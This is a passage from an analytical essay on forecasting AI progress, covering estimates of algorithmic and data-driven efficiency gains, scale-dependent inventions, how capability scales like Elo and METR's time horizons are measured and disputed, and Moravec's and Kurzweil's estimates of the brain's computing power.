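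Estimates of software progress also depend on the choice of benchmark and passing score. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found that estimates can differ about tenfold depending on whether the researcher picks an easy or a difficult level of performance. An early method might need almost unlimited compute to reach a difficult level, so researchers would attribute nearly all the improvement to better algorithms. Developers may also train their models with particular benchmarks in mind, which raises scores more than usefulness.

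In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led both studies that bear his name, says his best guess is now tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He warns that this guess might change from one day to the next. Different methods agree that better software reduces the compute needed several-fold a year, so that claim is fairly well supported, but none of them can settle whether the figure is three or ten. Over five years, threefold a year compounds to about 240-fold, and tenfold to 100,000-fold.

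### Better data

*Most algorithmic progress is data progress* relays an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge that forecasters use "algorithmic progress" to mean whatever improvement remains after accounting for compute. He thinks most of that improvement comes from better training data rather than better algorithms.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this idea directly. They took one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models with different combinations of recipe and data. With $10^{19}$ FLOP, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one reduced it by only a factor of 3.7.

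Multiplied together, these gains would come to 44-fold. When Patel and Han changed both at once, however, efficiency rose 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over the six years. Their experiment supports Millidge on the importance of data but shows much slower progress than the other estimates. They used small models and relatively easy multiple-choice questions, and left out synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

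If the gains come mainly from data, it is unclear how long they can continue. Most newer datasets are more carefully filtered versions of the same web scrape, and researchers can only filter it so many times. Careful filtering may also help small models most, because a large model has the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. But new material from experts could sustain the gains, as could the synthetic data and reinforcement learning that Patel and Han left out.

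### Gains that appear only at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT tried to find the individual inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They started with a small modern language model of 3.6 million parameters. Using a procedure called ablation, they replaced one part at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same prediction error.

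| Modern part | Older part | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer | Normalisation after each layer | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser | Plain gradient descent | 1.87 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | Under 1.05 |

These parts control how the model represents word order, keeps its internal numbers in a workable range and adjusts its parameters during training. Each saves less than a factor of two. When the researchers put four of the older parts back at once, the loss was only 1.33-fold, compared with the 3.43-fold expected from the separate results. The older parts apparently work better with one another than with modern ones, so multiplying separate gains exaggerates the total.

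Next, they compared whole designs. Before 2017, the leading language models were often LSTMs, which read a text one word at a time. Transformers, which have since replaced them, process all the words of a passage in parallel. At about $10^{15}$ FLOP, the modern Transformer needed roughly an eighth of the compute of an LSTM. Adding published estimates for sparse models, better data and better ways to split text into tokens brought the total reduction in compute to about 76-fold, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

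They propose that the Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. In their experiments it rose from about 6-fold at $10^{15}$ FLOP to 26-fold at $3 \times 10^{16}$. They extrapolated to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, the size they took for a large training run in 2023, where switching to the early Transformer saves a factor of 352. A second change, known as Chinchilla, came in 2022, when developers learned to use relatively more text and smaller models. It saves another factor of 3.7 at that size, and all the other inventions combined save a factor of only 2.6. Together the three factors give a gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year (the paper's abstract gives 6,930-fold). Measured in logarithms, 88% of the gain comes from the two changes whose benefits grow with scale.

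To see how one invention can produce years of measured progress, suppose a model's error falls as a power of compute. Such a fitted relation is called a scaling law. The old method has an error of $aC^{-\alpha}$ and the new one $bC^{-\beta}$. Setting the errors equal gives the saving from using the new method in a run of size $C$:

$$\frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C} = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\,\beta/\alpha - 1}$$

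If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, the saving is the same at every scale. If $\beta$ is larger, the saving grows without limit as runs get bigger.

In a hypothetical example, a new method saves a factor of only 1.1 at $10^{18}$ FLOP, and the saving doubles whenever compute rises a hundredfold. A developer adopts the method in year 0 and afterwards changes only its training compute, which grows 4.6-fold a year, close to the recent trend.

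| Year | Training compute, in FLOP | Saving relative to the old method | Saving relative to the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10^{18}$ | 1.1 | 1 |
| 3 | $10^{20}$ | 2.2 | 1 |
| 6 | $10^{22}$ | 4.4 | 1 |
| 9 | $10^{24}$ | 8.8 | 1 |

Although nobody has invented anything since year 0, efficiency improves by 26% a year for nine years relative to the old method, but not at all relative to the new one. A university laboratory that still trains at $10^{18}$ FLOP has gained 10% in total. Gundlach and colleagues find the same effect in their extrapolation, where a series of ever-larger sparse Transformers improves by about 63% a year measured against LSTMs and by 0% against ordinary Transformers.

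This is a serious problem for forecasts that treat software progress as an independent trend. For example, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, multiply yearly factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms to get about 11, which they round down to 10. They attribute the algorithmic gains mainly to many small changes that add up, the opposite of what the MIT experiments suggest. If part of the factor of 3 exists only because training runs keep growing, it would shrink as soon as the investment factor did.

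The MIT account's numbers are more precise than its evidence justifies. The researchers trained LSTMs with less than $10^{17}$ FLOP and extrapolated the results across five or more orders of magnitude. The two savings of 6- and 26-fold imply that the Transformer's advantage grows roughly as $C^{0.42}$. Extrapolating to $10^{23}$ FLOP gives an advantage of about 14,000-fold, or about 2,800-fold if the exponent is a quarter lower. Researchers have also spent years tuning large Transformers and hardly any time tuning large LSTMs, so the comparison may be unfair to LSTMs.

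Some newer evidence suggests that scale matters even more than Gundlach and colleagues thought. They assumed that sparse models give a constant twofold saving, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies in which the saving grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold saving at $10^{22}$ FLOP, and the other estimates 20-fold at only $10^{20}$. The large difference between these estimates shows how uncertain such measurements are.

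### If compute growth slows

Forethought, a research organisation, calculates how much efficiency would have improved if training runs had never grown. Using the first version of the MIT results, it estimates that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 for a developer at the frontier, but only 155-fold for one who kept training runs at $10^{18}$ FLOP. These gains are equivalent to about 3.5-fold and 1.9-fold a year. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from the Transformer, so a developer who already had Transformers would have gained much less.

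Slower growth in compute would hold back software in a second way, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, members of a University of Chicago group report that their review found the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. An invention that saves 10% of the compute in a small experiment looks much like a statistical fluke, and researchers may drop it without learning that it would have cut compute use by a factor of nine in a large run.

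Whitfill and colleagues turn this dependence into a model. Let $A$ be the efficiency of algorithms and $E$ the compute available for experiments:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

The positive constant $\beta$ reflects how much harder each further improvement is to find, and $\lambda$ how much experiments help. Dividing both sides by $A$ shows that its growth rate is proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. This ratio settles down only when $A^{\beta}$ grows as fast as $E^{\lambda}$, so in the long run

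$$\text{growth rate of } A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} \times \text{growth rate of } E$$

If compute grows half as fast, algorithms eventually improve half as fast too. Suppose compute now grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improve 3.5-fold. If budgets stopped growing and compute rose only 1.4-fold a year, as in Nesov's calculation, algorithmic progress would fall to about 1.3-fold a year, and effective compute would grow roughly 1.9-fold. A forecaster who assumed that software progress didn't depend on compute would expect effective compute to grow 4.9-fold (1.4 × 3.5).

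That is probably too pessimistic, because compute is the only input to research in the model. Researchers' effort also matters, and so would AI systems that take over some of their work. Ho also observes that models had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which he thinks is easier to explain by better data than by scale. A slowdown in compute would therefore probably slow software progress without stopping it, and the existing estimates don't allow a much more precise forecast.

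The past may also be a poor guide to what researchers will find at larger scales. Forethought argues that if some methods work only in very large runs, growth in compute lets researchers test methods that nobody could have tested before. Someone who expects compute to keep growing for a few more years could reasonably expect new inventions as important as the Transformer. It is just as possible that none will appear, since a single change of design accounts for 72% of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale, and one example can't establish how often such inventions occur.

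### What efficiency leaves out

By definition, these estimates measure how much less compute is needed to do something models can already do, so they cannot include new abilities. If an older method levels off below the required performance, no amount of compute will get it there, and the ratio $C_{\text{old}}/C_{\text{new}}$ is infinite or undefined. Researchers drop such cases or pick an easier task, which removes the most important advances from the data.

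Other improvements are valuable without reducing the number of operations. Some prevent a long training run from failing halfway through, and others speed up the same calculations. Patel and Han think new model designs since 2019 have helped mainly by making very large runs possible, which wouldn't show up in a comparison of small runs. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made language models far more useful without reducing the computation needed for pre-training.

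Training compute is also only part of the cost. Scher compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The second came out seven and a half months later and scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute, which is rapid progress in training efficiency. But its price per token is about the same and it generates many more tokens to reach an answer, so a customer who only needed the older model's abilities would pay more to get them from the newer one.

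None of the estimates addresses Lanier's main complaint, that large programs are brittle and hard to maintain. A benchmark measures how often a model gets the right answer, usually on short, separate tasks, and not whether a million-line system will still work after five years of changes. (Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen later raised a different objection, that understanding the mind gets more complicated as one learns more about it.) AI has made software easier to write. The achievements that Genewein and colleagues list include the conversion of Bun, a 500,000-line program, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Its developers will learn only over the following years how much work the new version takes to maintain.

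## Whether capability grows exponentially, and on what scale

Effective compute has grown exponentially, though its exact rate is uncertain. The argument's next premise is that machines become more capable as effective compute grows. Whether capability also grows exponentially depends partly on how one measures it.

### Ratings, odds and errors

In a second post for the CITP blog, Felten charts the Elo ratings of chess programs since the 1980s. A player rated 100 points above another should win 64% of the time. The ratings rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power grew exponentially and chess algorithms improved at a similar pace. Felten considers Elo the natural measure of chess skill, so he concludes that exponential improvement in the inputs produced only linear improvement in play.

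Elo ratings are logarithmic, though. If a player leads by $d$ points and wins with probability $p$, the odds of winning are

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = 10^{d/400}$$

so every 400 points multiply the odds by ten. If a program gains 50 points a year, its odds of beating its original version double about every 2.4 years. The rating grows linearly and the odds grow exponentially, although both describe the same games. Felten's chart is good evidence that each doubling of computing power buys roughly the same number of points. It can't settle whether points or odds are the better unit, and at some stage neither matters much. A program that is 800 points ahead already wins 99% of its games.

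Moravec's vision tasks raised the same problem, and Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that it affects every claim that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall. He thinks AI capability has no scale like Celsius, where every unit is the same size. If he is right, general capability has no single correct growth rate. But forecasters can still predict quantities that matter in their own right, such as how often a system makes mistakes or how long a job it can finish.

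Scaling laws lead to the same ambiguity. If error falls as $aC^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ is training compute, then each halving of the error takes $2^{1/\alpha}$ times as much compute as the last. With $\alpha = 0.1$, that is a factor of 1,024. Suppose a model's error rate on some test follows this law from a starting point of 20%, and training compute grows 4.4-fold a year, as it has since 2010:

| Year | Training compute | Error rate | Correct answers | Questions per error |
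|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 80% | 5 |
| 4.7 | 1,000 | 10% | 90% | 10 |
| 9.4 | 1 million | 5% | 95% | 20 |
| 14 | 1 billion | 2.5% | 97.5% | 40 |

On a chart of correct answers, progress seems to be running out, because each period adds half as many percentage points as the one before. On a chart of questions per error, the same model improves exponentially. (Many scaling laws also include a minimum error that no amount of compute removes. In that case, the number of questions per error would eventually level off too.)

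The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks, works much like an Elo rating. In the statistical model behind such indexes, each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of answering a given question correctly by a constant factor. The scale has no natural zero, so progress can be measured in points gained, but a doubling of the score has no meaning.

Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI, using its own version of the index, gets 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Anthropic's version has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, by METR's estimate in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

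This steady gain in ECI points becomes exponential growth when converted into task lengths. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, cites a rule of thumb that each five-point gain in ECI goes with a doubling in the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time. At 14 points a year, that length doubles 2.8 times a year, or grows about sevenfold.

### How METR measures time horizons

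Most recent claims that AI improves exponentially are based on the length of the tasks it can complete. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit, proposed this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A task's length is the time a skilled human takes to complete it, and a model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

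METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task under time pressure, usually with the same instructions and tools that the AI will get. They have about five years of experience on average. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that attempts of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. Next, it runs each AI agent six times on every task, and a program scores the results. Finally, it fits a curve for the probability $p$ that the agent completes a task of human length $t$:

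$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the formula gives one half. METR plots $h$ against each model's release date on a logarithmic axis and fits a straight line.

The horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the AI works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A task must also be a single coherent piece of work, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

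| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
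| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | |

The first five rows come from METR (2026), the January release of its current task suite. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, so the first five rows aren't strictly comparable with the last two.

The doubling time of METR's time horizon depends heavily on the starting date. It is 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Over two years, these rates would lengthen the horizon about 13-fold, 48-fold and 300-fold.

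The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. When METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. None of the AI models had changed, but METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties.

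The suite has too few long tasks. Only 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. To find a model's limit, METR also needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. The journalist Timothy Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that this is why the model's interval extends to 66 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so the suite can show that the newest models are better than those of 2025, but not how much better.

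Other critics doubt what the measurements mean even within the reliable range. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the human times come from a small, biased sample and that the tasks are unrealistic, partly because almost none involve working with others and few carry a penalty for mistakes. METR agrees that its tasks are much cleaner than real work. It compares a two-hour task to work that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, since an employee who knows the project would often need less time.

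The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the tasks cover only software. Because the bar is low, a 16-hour horizon doesn't show that a model can replace an engineer for two days. The low bar matters less for the growth rate, because METR finds similar trends at 50% and 80% success.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined tasks beyond software development, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential trends, but at very different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model's time horizon on software is little guide to how long a job it could do in another field.

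### Fewer errors and longer tasks

Exponentially longer tasks don't require an equally dramatic change inside the model. Suppose a task consists of $n$ steps, an AI gets each step right with probability $q$, and a single mistake ruins the result. The AI then succeeds with probability $q^n$, and has even odds when

$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln q} \approx \frac{0.69}{1-q}$$

An AI that succeeds at each step 99% of the time has even odds of completing a 69-step task. Raising that rate to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, extends the task to 693 steps, about ten times as many. If the error rate per step halves every seven months, the length of task the AI can complete at even odds doubles in the same time. A test of single steps over that period would show accuracy leveling off just below 100%.

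The model also predicts how much shorter tasks must be for the AI to succeed 80% of the time:

$$\frac{n_{80}}{n_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32$$

The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR first measured 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of less than a tenth. The ratio varies between models. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is about four hours, at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, which is still below the predicted third.

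A single error rate can't explain this, because tasks of the same length differ in how hard they are for an AI. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips caused most failures, far more tasks would have had mixed results.

Differences between tasks are enough to make the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon lower than the constant-error model predicts, even if each kind of task follows that model exactly. Suppose an AI's chance of success halves with every half hour of task length for a third of tasks, every 5 hours for another third, and every 50 hours for the rest. Averaged over all the tasks, its 50% horizon is about 4.3 hours and its 80% horizon is about 32 minutes, an eighth as long.

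The low ratio is therefore evidence against a single error rate for all tasks, but not against exponential growth. Halving the error rate on all three kinds of task would double both horizons and leave the ratio unchanged. But GPT-5 always fails some tasks, which suggests that progress also depends on models gaining skills they lacked entirely. The constant-error model gives no reason to expect this to happen at a steady rate.

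The models' predictions differ more for jobs that require high reliability. From Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of 289 minutes, the constant-error model predicts 99% success on tasks of about four minutes. A curve of METR's form that matches both measured horizons predicts 99% success only on tasks of about seven seconds. Both numbers are extrapolations, and METR says it would need many more very short tasks to measure the 99% horizon. Marcus is right that we can learn almost nothing about reliability at this level from the published horizons.

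### Testing the shape of the trend

METR originally preferred an exponential because it fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Three studies from 2026 examine the question more closely.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to earlier data on four measures of capability, then checked how well each curve predicted the following months. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon and an index of maths benchmarks. A pair of straight lines described these three best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

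The fourth measure, an index from the benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in recent training. But the data cover only about a year before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

The best fit for METR's data is two straight lines on a logarithmic scale, which means exponential growth that switched once to a shorter doubling time. This doesn't imply that progress will keep accelerating, but several curves that keep bending upwards fit nearly as well, and Epoch AI concludes that it can't determine a precise growth rate. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers. That makes these fields well suited to reinforcement learning, so progress elsewhere may not have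 sped up as much.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion from METR's data. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models and found that its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025. The curve fit the data much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 instead of 340.

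This comparison favours the logistic curve because the researchers measured errors in minutes, while METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. When errors are measured in minutes, the result depends almost entirely on the newest models. A curve that predicts ten minutes for GPT-4, whose horizon is five, adds only 25 to the sum of squared errors, but one that underestimates a 173-minute horizon by 10% adds about 300. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them.

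Later data count against their simple curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. METR's estimates at the time were 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 138 minutes for GPT-5 in August, so a June inflection implies a ceiling of roughly three to four and a half hours. The researchers' data end with a model from November 2025 and omit Opus 4.5, which METR had added in December at 4.8 hours. Opus 4.6 followed in February, and even the lower bound of its interval is five hours.

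The paper's second model, which is harder to dismiss, treats an AI system's horizon as the product of base ability and reasoning ability, each following its own logistic curve. The estimated inflection points are November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. Because both factors have ceilings, their product must also level off. The researchers acknowledge building in this limit and say that growth would continue if there were another breakthrough as large as reasoning. Their model is a version of Kurzweil's succession of S-curves that doesn't assume another curve will follow. Its forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026, by which time the best AI systems were already too capable for METR's task suite.

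In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), Nguyen and Fithian questioned the scale rather than the trend. They reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same difficulty for AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. Elsewhere, difficulty rose roughly with the logarithm of human time. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though METR's chart shows both as tenfold gains.

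Their curves predicted held-out results better than the standard method on all 12 of their measures, with most of the improvement coming from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. They also found more evidence against the idea that agents fail because of random slips. Agents got the same result every time in 83% of sets of repeated attempts, compared with the roughly 60% expected if each attempt were independent.

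Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. They estimated each system's general ability and rescaled it, and the results were almost identical to METR's published horizons, closer than their own improved horizons were. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of steadily rising ability, and more like the ECI than its vertical axis suggests, with the labels in minutes and hours being somewhat misleading.

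Their result also limits how far one can extrapolate. The longest tasks in the suite take humans about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising with human time in the same way beyond that. A month-long project might be slightly harder for an AI than a week-long one, or vastly harder. In some fields, human time may not be a useful guide at all. It predicted AI success poorly in METR's tests of video understanding and in a separate study of a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

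### Real research inside AI companies

Naam argues that such benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. From records that OpenAI and Google published of how their own staff use AI, he calculates that models are 80% reliable on tasks of only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allows for faulty tools and for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. The METR horizons he estimates for current models from their ECI scores are 41 times his Google figure and 33 times his OpenAI figure, and he says the gap is widening.

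OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, broadly supports him on the size of the gap. In October, agents completed 46% of the research tasks that OpenAI estimated would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The figures for March were 23% and 13%. One can draw a curve of METR's form through each month's pair of figures, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths:

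| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

These estimates are rough, since each curve rests on two points and the 80% horizons lie far outside the range of the data. They support Naam's claim that agents are reliable only on short tasks and that this has changed slowly. But at a 50% success rate, the horizon on OpenAI's real work has grown about as fast as METR's, which doubled every four months measured from 2023, or every six measured from 2019. So whether real work is falling further behind the benchmark depends on the success rate required.

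Naam's 33-fold gap is also partly extrapolated. The last 80% horizon he cites from METR is four hours for Mythos Preview, about 15 times his figure for OpenAI. He gets the remaining factor of two by using ECI scores to estimate horizons that METR hasn't measured.

One reply to Naam is that METR and OpenAI measure human time differently. METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it well might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume such an expert, a task it puts at 16 minutes could take one of METR's contractors 2 hours 40 minutes, and the gap would shrink from 33-fold to about threefold. With a doubling every four months, a threefold gap is a lag of about seven months. Naam knows of this difference and replies that the gaps are much larger than tenfold. He is right that it can't account for all of them, but it could account for most. A constant factor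 can't explain a widening gap, though, because it changes a trend's level and not its growth rate.

Changes in how staff use AI could explain a widening gap. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved, iXBT reports. Suppose an agent completes 90% of routine three-hour tasks and 30% of difficult ones, and 80% of the tasks it gets are routine. Its overall success rate is 78%. A better agent completes 95% of the routine tasks and 45% of the difficult ones, but its users trust it with more difficult work, so only 40% of its tasks are routine. Its success rate falls to 65%, although it is better at both kinds of task. The success rate can also overstate improvement, if researchers learn which tasks an agent handles well and stop giving it the rest. Without a fixed set of tasks, OpenAI's figures can't separate the effect of better models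 from the effect of different assignments, so they are weak evidence about the growth rate.

Success rates also vary a great deal between tasks, and a single horizon for AI research would not show most of this variation. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, 35% of assignments to launch them, and 25% of assignments to write code for running finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates in broader categories for August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

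METR has begun to test less tidy work too. In November 2026, it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. That is evidence against the plateau that Ge and colleagues thought plausible, at least for work that a program can check. The models did worse on tasks that need judgement. They designed evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

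Another METR measure uses money instead of hours. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and human researchers achieve the same improvement for the same cost. The AI is better value than people only on budgets below this. METR tested the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. The best two were GPT-5.5, which made training about 1% faster, and Opus 4.8, which made it about 1.5% faster.

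These results are hard to compare with time horizons because the contest began from a program that people had already improved dozens of times, and most of the human effort had gone into ideas that failed. But research often consists of improving something that experts have already worked on for years. A model's ability to finish a well-defined 16-hour task doesn't show how much it can add to such work, or how quickly further improvements will get harder.

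## Measuring the brain in computer operations

A chart of computing speed has no mark on it for human intelligence. To get a date from the chart, forecasters needed a target, and many of them took it from the brain. Suppose a fixed sum buys $S_0$ operations a second in year $t_0$, this speed doubles every $T$ years, and matching a brain takes $R$ operations a second. The sum will then buy a brain's worth of computing in the year

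$$t = t_0 + T \log_2 \frac{R}{S_0}$$

Chip data supply everything in this formula except $R$.

The forecaster also has to choose how much the computer should cost, and Moravec chose $1,000. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of 100 of his target for computing power, but they cost tens of millions of dollars. He saw no reason to spend that much on imitating one person, since human-like machines would make economic sense only once they cost less than people.

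### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, started from the retina because biologists understand it unusually well and robot vision programs do a similar job. About a million nerve fibres leave the human retina, each signalling an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and he put the rate at ten images a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions for each such detection, which gives

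$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9 \text{ instructions a second}$$

or 1,000 MIPS. Moravec took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it came to 100 million MIPS, or $10^{14}$ instructions a second.

Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, put the personal computers of 1997 at just over 100 MIPS, about a millionth of the brain's computing power. Closing that gap would take 20 doublings. If speed doubled every year, as he thought it was then doing, computers would match the brain in 2017. If it doubled every 18 months, they would do so in 2027, and if every two years, in 2037. He predicted that cheap machines would have enough power in the 2020s.

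The count of detections is the firmest part of this calculation. The figure of 100 instructions covers only what a hand-written program did to detect edges and motion, and a retina may do more. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a review for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) gives retina-based estimates little weight, partly for this reason. Some neural networks that predict how retinal cells respond need far more computation than Moravec allowed for.

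Moravec's scaling from the retina to the brain by size is much weaker. The retina lines most of the inside of an eyeball over two centimetres across, so its area is about 11 square centimetres, but Moravec describes it as less than a centimetre square. With the larger area and the thickness he gives, half a millimetre, the brain is only about 2,700 times as large as the retina. He could also have scaled by the number of neurons, which he put at 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, a ratio of 1,000.

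| Basis for scaling | Brain relative to retina | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Number of neurons | 1,000 | $10^{12}$ |
| Volume, with a retina of 11 square centimetres | 2,700 | $3 \times 10^{12}$ |
| Volume, by Moravec's ratio | 100,000 | $10^{14}$ |

Moravec's target had risen over time. By his own account, he began in the 1970s with $10^{12}$, based on a comparison of switching in brains and circuits. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by neuron count and got $10^{13}$. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and this raised the target to $10^{14}$. The forecast date hardly changed. In the 1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to reach the target of the time by 2020 or 2030, and in the 1990s he expected a $1,000 computer to reach the higher one by about 2030. The later forecast required a hundred times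 as much computing per dollar, but new data had persuaded him that costs were falling faster.

Larger neurons usually have more connections, which is a reason to count them as doing more computation. However, much of the brain's volume is long-distance wiring, which carries signals but does little processing. It's also unclear whether the retina and the cortex compute in similar ways. Carlsmith notes that some prominent kinds of processing in dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives signals, don't happen in the retina. Nobody knows what most circuits in the cortex compute, so nobody can write the equivalent of Moravec's 100-instruction program for them.

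One of Moravec's two checks on his total of 100 million MIPS uses the brain's memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. That is one megabyte per MIPS, the usual ratio in computers. This match is weak evidence about the brain. The figure of one byte per synapse is a guess, and Moravec himself says computers have this ratio because customers like machines that respond on a human timescale.

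Moravec also checked his estimate against chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining 200 million positions a second, which Moravec equated to 3 million MIPS, or 1/30 of his figure for a brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. Nothing else supports that fraction, though, and better software soon lowered it. In 2006, the program Deep Fritz beat the champion Vladimir Kramnik while examining about 8 million positions a second, or about 1/800 of a brain by Moravec's conversion.

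### Counting synapses

Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, and got $2 \times 10^{16}$ calculations a second. This is 200 times Moravec's figure, mainly because Kurzweil assumed that every connection is always busy.

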